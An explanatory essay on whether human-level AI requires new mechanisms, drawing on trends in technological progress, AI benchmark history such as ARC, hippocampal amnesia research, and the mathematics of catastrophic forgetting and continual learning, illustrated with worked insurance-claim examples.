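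Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 contained a jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 contained one equal to more than a hundred. Nuclear weapons, for example, increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at once. But the group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. They also depend on the curve that progress is expected to follow. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven jumps when compared with the usual straight or exponential trend, but none when compared with a steeper, hyperbolic one.

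Two of the trends come from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 show no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The error rate in image recognition also shows no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet won the main competition and set off the deep learning boom. The AlexNet comparison is weak because the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to extrapolate from.

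A large idea can speed up progress without causing a sudden jump. Soon after the first jet-propelled car appeared, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164, though the car did not advance the record by ten years' worth of progress at once. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer had a similar effect on language models. It started with a moderate advantage over the LSTM, and its lead grew as developers added computation.

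### Counting the insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to forecast AI progress from the history of its ideas. It listed major technical insights behind AI and their discoverers, going back as far as Han dynasty China. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, the model counts insights at least as significant as the LSTM and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. The user guesses what share of the insights needed for human-level AI researchers have already found, or uses a standard probability distribution instead, and the model extends the line to estimate when they will have found the rest.

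A simplified version shows how much depends on the guess. If insights arrived at a steady rate from 1945 to 2018, and a share s of the necessary ones was in hand by then, the remaining wait in years is

73 × (1 − s) / s

If researchers have found half of the needed insights, the wait is 73 years. If they have found 80 percent, it is about 18 years, and at 95 percent it is about 4. The formula doesn't depend on the number of insights on the list, so a longer or better list would hardly change the answer. It does rely on the history for a steady rate of discovery, but even that is doubtful. Epoch AI notes that assuming a steady rate is too optimistic if researchers found the easy ideas first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3 percent.

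Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimated the probability of AGI without guessing the share. He started from how often ambitious research goals succeed, then lowered the probability for each year since 1956 in which nobody had built AGI. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent. He also tried treating AGI as several separate goals that researchers had to reach, either in any order or one after another. This lowered the probability in the early decades of the field but barely changed it for 2036.

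Davidson assumed nothing about how many of the goals researchers had already reached by 2020, whereas the earlier calculation, in which the wait grew much longer, assumed that three ideas were still missing. This is why the two results seem to conflict. Needing several ideas makes human-level AI distant only if most of them are still missing, and we can't tell from a list of past discoveries whether they are.

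### Abilities that seemed to need a new mechanism

Old predictions about what AI lacked are in some ways a better test, because people made them before anyone knew the answer. In 2017, Lake and his co-authors listed learning to learn among the abilities AI lacked. Many researchers were then designing special training procedures for it. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 alongside seven smaller models of nearly the same design. Given a few worked sums in the prompt, a model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions only about half the time, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, almost always got them right.

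Scale closed most of that gap, but the model being scaled was a transformer, a design invented for translation three years earlier. A critic who said in 2016 that the field needed a new idea to close the gap would have been right in a sense, although researchers developed that idea for a different purpose.

In a 2019 lecture, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that the field had to move beyond fast, intuitive judgments to slow, deliberate thinking, and he suggested new kinds of network structure for the purpose. In 2022, Google researchers substantially improved multi-step reasoning by changing the prompt instead. When the examples in the prompt spelled out each step, the score of a model with 540 billion parameters on school mathematics problems rose from 18 to 57 percent, while small models gained little or nothing.

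The larger advance came in 2024 from a new training method. OpenAI had a model write out long attempts at problems, then used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to reason in the ways that had led to correct answers. OpenAI reported that the resulting model, o1, solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12 percent for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning was decades old, but nobody had made it work this well for reasoning in language models.

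ARC puzzles, which François Chollet published in 2019 while at Google, demand both abilities. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Making models larger, by itself, helped very little. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0 percent and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5 percent. When Chollet helped launch the prize in June 2024, he and his co-founder argued that progress towards AGI had stalled and that the field needed new ideas. Six months later o3, the successor to o1, scored 76 percent, although OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles.

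ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It reports that leading models' scores rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. More reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the gain, but added software also helped. In late 2025 the start-up Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 percent with a program that had the model repeatedly check and revise its solutions. Familiarity with the format may have helped too. ARC Prize noticed that a Google model correctly named the puzzles' colours when its prompt contained only numbers, which suggests that its training data included such puzzles. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

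The ARC record is the best historical evidence that scaling one method can stall until somebody adds another. It is also evidence against expecting the addition to be exotic, since as far as outsiders know, o3 was still a transformer. Measures of average efficiency obscure this kind of change. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a 10-fold increase in training computation, compared with 352-fold for the transformer. Yet on ARC, reasoning models achieved in months what larger models had not in four years.

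We can't use these cases to estimate how often predictions of a missing mechanism fail, because people remember the predictions that failed. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered the question correctly the following year, and the story has been popular since. It is a poor test, partly because LeCun's published interview explained the point in text. Critics have the opposite bias. They tend to drop an ability from their lists of what AI lacks once AI acquires it, which leaves only unsolved problems on the lists.

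A fair count would take a complete list from a particular year and follow every item on it. Of the ingredients Lake and his co-authors named, learning from a few examples in the prompt is the easiest to call solved, while researchers still argue about causal models and intuitive physics. A list from 1990 would have included catastrophic forgetting, which remains unsolved even after LSTMs, transformers and reasoning models.

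## What brains and brain injuries show

The human brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so the number of separate mechanisms it uses is some evidence of how many an AI might need. Brain injuries are useful evidence because they can destroy one ability and leave another intact. If a patient can no longer remember events but still learns skills, the two kinds of learning must depend on at least partly different parts of the brain.

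### H.M.

In September 1953 the American surgeon William Scoville operated on H.M., a 27-year-old man whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten, or even remember eating. He read the same magazines over and over. Ten months after his family moved house, he did not know the new address.

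His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and he showed no loss of reasoning or abstract thinking on tests. He scored 67 on a memory scale where 100 is average. He and the other badly affected patients could remember a three-digit number for several minutes, but forgot it once something distracted them.

Scoville and Milner examined ten patients. All eight who had lost part of the hippocampus on both sides had some memory loss, while one whose operation stopped short of the hippocampus had an excellent memory. Because the surgery always removed neighbouring tissue as well, the researchers could not tell how much of the memory loss came from damage to the hippocampus alone.

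H.M. could still learn in other ways. Milner later asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days, although he never remembered doing it before. According to *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), patients like him can also learn to read mirror-reversed print, and they can judge as well as anyone else whether a new item follows the hidden rules behind a list they have studied.

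In some ways H.M. was like the insurance office's AI assistant. He kept his old knowledge and could reason about whatever was in front of him, but he retained hardly anything new. But practice still changed his brain, whereas the assistant's weights stay fixed. His case shows that an adult can reason well without forming new memories of events. It doesn't show that intelligence could develop without them, because he had both hippocampi until he was 27.

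### Children with amnesia

Some people suffer similar damage much earlier. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) described three patients injured at birth, by the age of four and at nine. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events. Yet they went to mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

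Another well-known patient, Jon, lacked oxygen as a newborn, which badly damaged the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes one of his visits to the researchers' London laboratory, when the lift at the underground station was out of order. Jon climbed 171 steps to the street, then told the researchers he had taken the lift. When they asked how he knew, he said he always took it. He had no memory of the climb, but he had learned a general fact from earlier visits that he couldn't remember either.

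In a group of 18 such patients, the average IQ was 95 and the average memory score was 61, compared with 108 for similar people without the damage. Their literacy and numeracy were normal and their vocabulary was good. They may need more repetition to learn facts, though. Jon picks up a lot from television news and newspapers, but after watching old newsreels once, he recalled much less than the two people researchers compared him with.

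Language, general knowledge and ordinary reasoning seem able to develop without normal memory for events. After handling many insurance claims, someone like Jon might well learn that a certain garage inflates its estimates. But he would need written notes to know what a customer said on the phone last Tuesday.

These patients had not lost the whole hippocampus. In the group of 18 it was 28 to 62 percent smaller than normal, and Jon's remaining tissue became more active in a scanner when he thought about the few events he remembered. The age at injury may also matter, perhaps because a young brain is better at reorganising itself. A patient known as PS, who was injured at 40, kept the vocabulary learned before then but had trouble learning words and famous names that appeared afterwards. Within childhood the exact age seems to make little difference, since Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin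 found the same gap between memory for events and memory for facts in 11 patients, whether the injury happened around birth or later.

### A fast store and a slow store

The best-known explanation of such cases is the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995. They asked why the brain needs a hippocampus if old memories eventually survive without it, and why memories take so long to become independent of it, 15 years or more in some patients.

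Their answer rests on a trade-off between learning fast and learning what is generally true. Suppose a single number m stands for how much the garage usually overcharges, and each new bill x moves it by a fraction η of the difference:

m ← m + η(x − m)

With η = 1, m always equals the latest bill, so one honest bill erases years of experience. With η = 0.01, m stays close to the long-run average, and one unusual bill barely changes it. But if the garage starts charging differently, m takes 69 bills to get halfway to the new level. No value of η both records a single event immediately and preserves the general pattern.

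A neural network has the same difficulty with thousands of numbers at a time. McClelland and colleagues repeated a simulation by the psychologist David Rumelhart, in which a small network learned facts about living things, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly. The network went through the whole set of facts 500 times, changing in small steps. No one had labelled which things were alike, but because robins and canaries share most of their facts, the network came to represent them by similar patterns of activity. This let knowledge about one carry over to the other.

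The researchers then taught the network about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but began to make mistakes about other animals. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones made learning much slower but did little damage to what the network already knew. The first result is catastrophic forgetting, and the second is the reason for using replay in training.

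According to the theory, the brain avoids the trade-off by using two stores:

1. An event sets off activity across the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's folded outer layer.
2. The hippocampus quickly strengthens the connections among a small set of its own cells, which then act as an index to that activity.
3. Later, a reminder or a period of rest reactivates some of these cells. Their connections activate the others, and the hippocampus re-creates something like the original activity in the neocortex.
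4. Each repetition changes the connections in the neocortex a little. Because repetitions of many different events alternate, the neocortex learns what they have in common without losing older knowledge.

The fast store keeps memories apart by using few cells for each. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, point out that far fewer cells fire at a time in parts of the hippocampus than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. In a store of 10,000 cells where each memory uses 2,000 at random, any two memories share about 400 cells, a fifth of each. If each memory uses only 100, they share about one cell, a hundredth of each. The smaller overlap means that memories interfere with each other much less, but it also makes the store worse at bringing out what they have in common.

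Animal experiments support a gradual transfer. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampus to surgery within a day of learning something performed no better than chance when tested later. Rats that had the surgery after a longer delay did much better. If the memory had just faded with time, the longer delay should have made them perform worse.

Researchers still dispute how complete the transfer is. According to a rival account, multiple trace theory, people can eventually recall facts without the hippocampus and the tissue around it, but they always need these regions to recall events. Steinvorth and colleagues (2005) tested this on H.M. decades after his operation and found that he could not recount even childhood events in normal detail, although Scoville and Milner had thought his early memories were intact.

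The children with amnesia are also a problem for the 1995 theory, because they learn facts that, according to the theory, should go through the hippocampus first. Its defenders can reply that hearing a fact repeatedly on the news has the same effect as repetition inside the brain, since the neocortex changes a little each time. But another patient, Valentine, could state recent facts about her own life, such as the names of teachers, better than people without amnesia. Elward and Vargha-Khadem report that she seemed to learn these facts readily, which is hard to explain by slow repetition.

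Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised the theory in response to later findings. They accepted that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned, and that the hippocampus can generalise to some extent. They also suggested that replay can favour the experiences most relevant to an animal's goals. These changes make the two systems less sharply distinct. Both learn by changing connections, but at different speeds and with different numbers of active cells. One could count them as two mechanisms, or as one mechanism with two settings and a way of passing memories between them.

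### Replay during sleep

The theory requires the hippocampus to reactivate memories while the animal is doing something else, and recordings from rats suggest that it does. In 1994 experiments cited by McClelland and colleagues, researchers recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once while rats explored, and again while they rested or slept in a different place. Cells that fired together during exploration tended to fire together during sleep afterward, but not during sleep beforehand. The activity came in bursts of about a tenth of a second, called sharp waves, which can spread from the hippocampus to the neocortex.

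These recordings showed only a correlation, and in 1995 there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus re-creates old activity in the neocortex. In 2009 Girardeau and colleagues tested for causation by using electrical pulses to cut the bursts short while rats rested after maze training. Those rats learned the maze more slowly than others that received the same number of pulses outside the bursts. This is good evidence that the bursts help new memories last. It doesn't show that they also protect old knowledge from new learning, which matters at least as much for AI.

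### One mechanism, made larger

The neocortex may still run on a single general mechanism. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation, and that its regions differ mainly in what they connect to. Under a microscope, the layers look much alike across the regions for sight, hearing and touch. Byrnes's argument for one undiscovered learning algorithm relies on Mountcastle's proposal.

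Experiments on ferrets support the idea more directly. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the brain's pathway for hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does, and the ferrets treated lights as something they saw rather than heard. Similarly, in people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille.

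But the uniformity isn't complete. The motor cortex has very little of one cell layer that is thick in the visual cortex, and the ferrets' rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal visual cortex. The neocortex also works with other structures that are wired quite differently. Of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cortex.

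The comparison with apes also suggests that human intelligence did not need many new mechanisms. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued from cell counts that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six or seven million years ago, or perhaps 250,000 generations. Where the two genomes can be lined up, they differ in about 1.2 percent of single letters, or some 35 million, and most of these differences probably have no effect. At least one genetic change seems to have produced more of the same tissue. When researchers gave marmoset fetuses ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, they developed a larger neocortex.

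Evolution probably didn't add many elaborate new parts, because the time was short and the genetic difference is small, but a small change can still be decisive. In one British family, a change to a single letter of the gene FOXP2 causes a severe speech disorder. The number of neurons alone doesn't explain human intelligence. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as humans have.

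If evolution got from apes to people mostly by scaling up the brain, that is encouraging for scaling in general. But even rats have a hippocampus and the ability to learn throughout life, so evolution was scaling a brain that already had both. We therefore can't infer that scaling would bring a language model with fixed weights to human level. Part of the gap between people and apes may also come from culture, which requires brains that keep learning, because each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered.

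### Does AI need a hippocampus?

Park (2026) argues in *Position*, a position paper from the leading machine learning conference ICML, that human-level AI needs at least an artificial equivalent of the hippocampus. He distinguishes explicit memory, which covers facts and events that people can consciously recall, from implicit memory, which covers habits and skills. He argues that language models learn the way people form habits, through many small corrections in response to errors, whereas the hippocampus can store an event after one exposure by linking things that occurred together. Park believes that long-term planning, reasoning with symbols and awareness of one's own knowledge depend on explicit memory, and that more training of the present kind will therefore not produce them in language models.

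He also specifies what an artificial version would have to do. It would represent each experience by a few active units out of many and strengthen the links between them, which are stored in a table A. Given part of an experience, S, it would find the rest by computing

S′ = σ(A S)

where σ keeps only the most strongly activated units. A second table would then turn S′ back into the original content. The system would have to manage this immediately after a single exposure, and prediction errors could not be the main driver of its updates. That requirement would exclude much of test-time training.

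The patients support only part of Park's argument. Park cites H.M. as evidence that losing the hippocampus causes a loss of higher abilities, but H.M.'s reasoning was intact and his arithmetic had improved. Adults with hippocampal damage have trouble imagining new scenes, which is relevant to planning, but Jon could imagine them as well as other people when researchers tested him in 2010. Park's definition of explicit memory includes facts, and the children with amnesia learned plenty of those, so AI might still need explicit memory in some form. It is doubtful, though, that this means AI needs a hippocampus.

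His claim is also hard to test on existing models. He accepts that they solve many mathematical problems well and that their planning has improved significantly, but he attributes this to habit-like learning on a scale no person could match. He thinks a failure can show that a model lacks explicit memory, but a success proves little because the model's developers may have trained it on similar problems. As a better test, he proposes training a model without any multiplication problems, teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication, and seeing whether it can multiply.

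Researchers disagree about which part of the brain a language model resembles. Park compares it to the basal ganglia, which are involved in habits, while proponents of the theory of complementary learning systems compare neural networks to the neocortex. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, treats software that looks up documents for a model as the counterpart of the hippocampus. On that view, AI already has both a fast and a slow memory store. Park objects that such software only accumulates text, and that the model has no information about what is in the database until a passage appears in its context window.

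Even if everyone agreed on the comparison, a working brain would show only that its design is sufficient for human-level intelligence, not necessary. Removing the fuel pump stops a petrol car, but electric cars run without one. Park himself says AI doesn't need to copy the brain's physical structure, and calls the brain's design a promising pathway.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, quotes the old complaint that copying biology is like "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane". He thinks engineers can still learn from brains, especially about learning on the spot, but brains and neural networks work under very different constraints. A brain runs on about 20 watts, can't keep an exact recording of its experience, and can't be copied so that one copy retrains while the other keeps working. Neural networks don't have these limits, so developers may be able to do without some of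 what the hippocampus does.

Machines have constraints of their own. Moving a model's weights from memory to the processor takes a lot of energy, so data centres save by handling many requests together. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy for each token as

m + k / b

where b is the number of requests the processor handles at once, k is the fixed cost of loading the weights, and m is the cost that remains however many requests share the load. If every customer's assistant had its own weights, b would fall towards 1 and each customer would bear nearly all of k. Small corrections such as LoRA would reduce the problem. A brain serves only one person, so evolution never had to deal with it. An assistant that learned as people do might therefore be possible and still cost too much to offer.

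The trade-off between fast and slow learning is the brain evidence that applies most directly to AI, because McClelland and colleagues demonstrated it in an artificial network. It gives developers a reason to store new experience quickly and mix it with the old gradually. They may not need a new idea for that, since a hard disk can already store the experience quickly and a training schedule might handle the gradual mixing.

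## What mathematics says about why networks forget

The network that McClelland and colleagues trained on penguins alone began to make mistakes about other animals. The same thing happens in a network with only two weights, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose the insurance office uses a tiny network to score claims, where 1 means "pay" and −1 means "query". Two numbers describe each claim. The first, x₁, measures how far the claim concerns car repairs, and x₂ measures how far it involves the garage that inflates its estimates. The network computes

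score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

It has already learned to pay ordinary repair claims. Those claims have input (1, 0), and its weights are also (1, 0), so it scores them 1. Now it has to learn a claim from the garage, with input (0.6, 0.8) and target −1. It currently scores that claim 0.6, which is 1.6 too high.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input on that weight. The weights therefore move in the direction of the new input until the error is gone:

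(1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The garage's claim now scores −1, as it should, but the score for an ordinary repair claim has fallen from 1 to 0.04, because part of the correction made in training applies to car repairs in general.

The weights (1, −2) would have given the right score for both claims, so the network had enough capacity to store both. Training didn't find these weights because the two inputs overlap and because it used only the new claim. The overlap is the inner product of the inputs, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the old score falls by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old score would not have changed.

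The order of training matters too. If a network starts from (0, 0) and learns the garage's claim first, then ordinary claims, its weights end at (1, −0.8). These weights are right for ordinary claims but give the garage's claim a score of −0.04. If training keeps alternating between the two claims, the weights approach (1, −2). The score for an ordinary claim is 0.04 after the first round on the garage's claim, 0.65 after the second and 0.98 after the fifth. Replaying a single old example is enough to fix the problem here.

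### From two weights to billions

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Let g_old be the gradient of the error on the old material and g_new the gradient on the new material. One step of training on the new material changes the weights by −η g_new, so the old error changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Training on the new material also improves performance on the old if the inner product is positive, and worsens it if the inner product is negative.

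This formula is least informative just when forgetting usually begins. A network that has finished learning the old material is near the lowest point of the old error, where g_old is close to zero. What matters there is how steeply the error rises as the weights move away:

ΔL_old ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

Δw is the total change in the weights, and H is the curvature, which measures how sharply the old error bends in each direction. The increase in error is half the squared change, weighted by the curvature. For the ordinary repair claim, the error is ½(w₁ − 1)², so the curvature is 1 along w₁ and 0 along w₂. Training on the garage's claim moved w₁ by 0.96, which added ½ × 0.96² = 0.46 to the old error. It moved w₂ further, by 1.28, but this added nothing to the old error because ordinary claims don't involve the garage.

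Halving the change in the weights cuts the damage to a quarter, which is one reason to expect light fine-tuning to do relatively little harm. Judging by the formula, another way to limit the damage is to change the weights only in directions where the old error is nearly flat. A large network probably has many such directions, but finding them takes a lot of computation. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to important weights, therefore keeps only one number per weight.

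### Stability and plasticity

A network must be plastic enough to learn new tasks and stable enough to keep its knowledge of old ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, list this trade-off among the standard concerns of continual learning. Stopping the training on the garage's claim early shows how it works:

| Share of the full change made | Ordinary claim (target 1) | Garage's claim (target −1) |
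|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A quarter | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| All | 0.04 | −1.00 |

A smaller step size only makes the network move down this table more slowly. Training needs some information about the old task to reach the right answer for both claims.

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) shows what information is enough for linear models like this one. The learner stores one set of weights that fits every task so far, along with the free directions, in which the weights can move without losing that fit. Here it would store the weights (1, 0) and the direction (0, 1). It then calculates how far to move in that direction to fit the garage's claim. Solving 0.6 + 0.8a = −1 gives a distance of a = −2, so the weights go straight to (1, −2). New tasks can only reduce the number of free directions, so the store never grows. But it could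 be enormous at the start, because a network with n weights may have almost n free directions, each described by n numbers.

Once there are no free directions left, no training method can avoid the conflict. A network with only the weight w₁, for example, would need w₁ = 1 for ordinary claims and about −1.67 for the garage's.

### How bad forgetting can get

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies the same kind of model with any number of weights and tasks. It assumes that the model trains on each task alone until it fits that task perfectly, and that there is one set of weights, of limited size, that fits all the tasks. It measures forgetting as the average squared error over all the tasks seen so far, which lies between 0 and 1 under these assumptions.

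For two tasks learned once each, they proved that forgetting is guaranteed to be zero for all targets only if the angles between the tasks' inputs are all 0 or 90 degrees. Very similar and very different tasks therefore cause fairly little forgetting. The worst angle is 45 degrees, where the inputs overlap enough for learning the second task to interfere with the first, but not enough for the second task's solution to also work for the first.

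In a long series of tasks that never repeat, forgetting can come as close to 1 as you like. Evron and colleagues constructed such a series by making consecutive tasks very similar. The weights then get hardly any closer to the solution that fits all the tasks, while many small shifts move them far from what the early tasks required.

Repetition changes the result. If the same tasks keep returning, either in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero even though the learner stores no old examples. With two alternating tasks, the worst possible forgetting after k rounds of training is approximately

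1 / (2e(k − 1))

where e is about 2.718, so after 20 rounds it is below 0.01. The guarantees for more tasks are much weaker. For ten tasks in a fixed cycle, the bound that doesn't depend on the size of the model ensures forgetting below 0.1 only after a million rounds, although the true worst case may be far better.

Most of an insurance clerk's cases resemble earlier ones, so a network that learned from them as they arrived would be closer to the repeating case than to the constructed series. It could still forget what it learned from a flood that happens once in twenty years. The theorems also apply only to linear models. Very wide neural networks can behave almost like linear ones under certain conditions, but large language models probably don't. The theorems therefore explain how forgetting can happen but don't predict how much will occur.

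### Never forgetting anything

Evron and colleagues analysed a learner that does nothing to protect its old knowledge. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked what a learner would need to never forget, whatever tasks came next.

Their definition covers nearly every method. The learner sees the data for one task at a time, and it can carry forward its weights and any other information. The researchers don't specify the test that decides whether a set of weights passes a task. An optimal learner always has weights that pass every task so far, for any sequence of permitted tasks.

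Each task thus allows a set of weights, and the learner has to find a point that all these sets share. An ordinary repair claim allows every point on the line w₁ = 1, and the garage's claim allows every point on another line. The two lines cross at (1, −2).

Knoblauch and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard if the allowed sets can include every polytope (a flat-sided shape, such as a cube or pyramid, in any number of dimensions). No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

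They also proved, under some further conditions, that an optimal learner needs what they call perfect memory. It must be able to reconstruct every solution that past tasks have not ruled out, or at least one from each group of solutions that no task could distinguish. Otherwise it might discard the only solution that the next task allows. A learner that kept the weights (1, 0) and lost the rest of the line w₁ = 1 could not determine that (1, −2) is also safe for ordinary claims. Keeping every old example would provide perfect memory, but it isn't required.

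The hardness result depends heavily on allowing any sequence of tasks. Peng and colleagues point out that the difficulty lies in checking whether the tasks have a shared solution. They avoid this difficulty by assuming that one exists, and under that assumption their ideal learner never forgets. But it must find the complete set of best weights at every stage, which current methods cannot do for deep networks.

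Knoblauch and colleagues argue that even a linear model with a limit on its errors leads to an NP-hard problem. This claim seems too strong. If the learner keeps its old data, each training example adds just two linear inequalities on the weights, and linear programming can solve such a system in polynomial time.

Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to what works in practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three units can fit an arbitrary set of examples. Developers can still train networks with billions of weights, because real data is not arbitrary and developers can accept a good solution instead of a perfect one. People forget things too, so AI could reach human level even if it sometimes forgets.

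Knoblauch and colleagues use the requirement of perfect memory to explain why replay had done better in comparisons than methods that only penalise changes to the weights. Stored examples approximate the old tasks directly, while a penalty relies on a strong assumption about where the solutions to old and new tasks overlap.

Storing the examples need not take much space. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 30 million words in a working year, about 180 megabytes of plain text. *Continual Learning* (2023), a review of papers from four major machine learning conferences, found that most research nonetheless assumes tight limits on storage. For an office assistant, the computation needed to retrain on the old material would cost more than storing it.

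### How much a network can hold

Replay can't help a network that has no storage capacity left. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

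In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember, using experiments on what they retained after reading text or looking at pictures. He concluded that people add about 2 bits a second to long-term memory and hold roughly a billion bits by middle age. The model's capacity is about 29 times that amount.

At the same rate, an employee would store roughly 7.2 million bits during six months in the insurance office, or 125 eight-hour days. Storing that in the model would take about 2 million parameters, or 0.025 percent of its total. A developer could add that many parameters by attaching LoRA corrections of 65,536 numbers each to 31 of the model's tables.

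The comparison is weak, however, because the two estimates measure different things. Landauer counted what people could show on memory tests, which leaves out most skills, such as recognising a troublesome letter. Morris and colleagues counted exact recall of random strings, and usable facts may take up more space. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models hold, per parameter, about 2 bits of knowledge they can use to answer questions. A released model has also already used some of its capacity on the trillions of words it trained on. The figures make it unlikely that models are too small to hold what an employee learns, but they don't show how much a model could add without losing something else.

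### Synapses that change at several speeds

Brains may have a harder version of this problem, because a synapse, the connection between two neurons, can probably take only a limited number of distinguishable strengths. Suppose there are N synapses, each either strong or weak. Every new memory requires a random pattern of strengths, and each synapse adopts its required strength with probability q. After t further memories, the trace of the original one, relative to the random noise from all the others, is

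√N · q · (1 − q)ᵗ

The choice of q involves the same trade-off between fast and slow learning. With a million synapses and q = 0.5, the trace starts at 500 times the noise but falls below it after 9 more memories. With q = 0.01, the trace starts at 10 times the noise but stays above it for 229 more memories.

In 2005, Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a way to soften this trade-off. In their model a synapse is still either strong or weak, but repeated signals in the same direction make it progressively less likely to switch. Because some synapses change easily and others hardly at all, memories fade much more gradually than in the formula above.

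In 2016, Marcus Benna and Fusi proposed a model that resembles a row of beakers joined by narrow tubes. The water level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. Each experience adds or removes water there, and the change slowly spreads to larger beakers further along and later flows back. In this model, the trace falls roughly as √(N/t), so with a million synapses it stays above the noise for about a million memories, compared with 229 for the simple slow synapses.

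Both models assume that memories are random and unrelated. They measure whether an ideal observer who already knew the pattern could detect it, so actual recall could be much worse. A network with such synapses would lose old knowledge more slowly. But slower change alone would not lead it to (1, −2), because getting there also depends on the direction in which the weights move.

### The big world hypothesis

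Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and Khurram Javed give a different reason why a learner should keep changing. According to an Alberta AI institute's summary of a talk by Javed (Amii, 2023), their "big world hypothesis" is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent could not represent the best way to act even with unlimited data. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* adds Sutton's point that the world also keeps changing.

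A small agent can benefit from constant updating even in a world that never changes. Suppose garages in the north overcharge by 10 percent and garages in the south by 30 percent, and the assistant can store only one number. It alternates between 100 claims from one region and 100 from the other. The best fixed estimate is 20 percent, which is wrong by 10 points every time. If the assistant instead moves its estimate halfway to each new bill, its errors after a change of region are 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, an average of about 0.4 points over the 100 claims. An assistant that could tell the regions apart and store a number for each would not need to update at all.

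The argument therefore seems to depend on the agent's size. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to remove this dependence by treating an agent as part of its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules switch cells on and off. The environment is then always larger than the agent. They propose that the agent should seek "interactivity", meaning behavior that is increasingly complex but still predictable from its past experience, and show that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks sustained interactivity poorly, while networks with only linear units did better as they grew.

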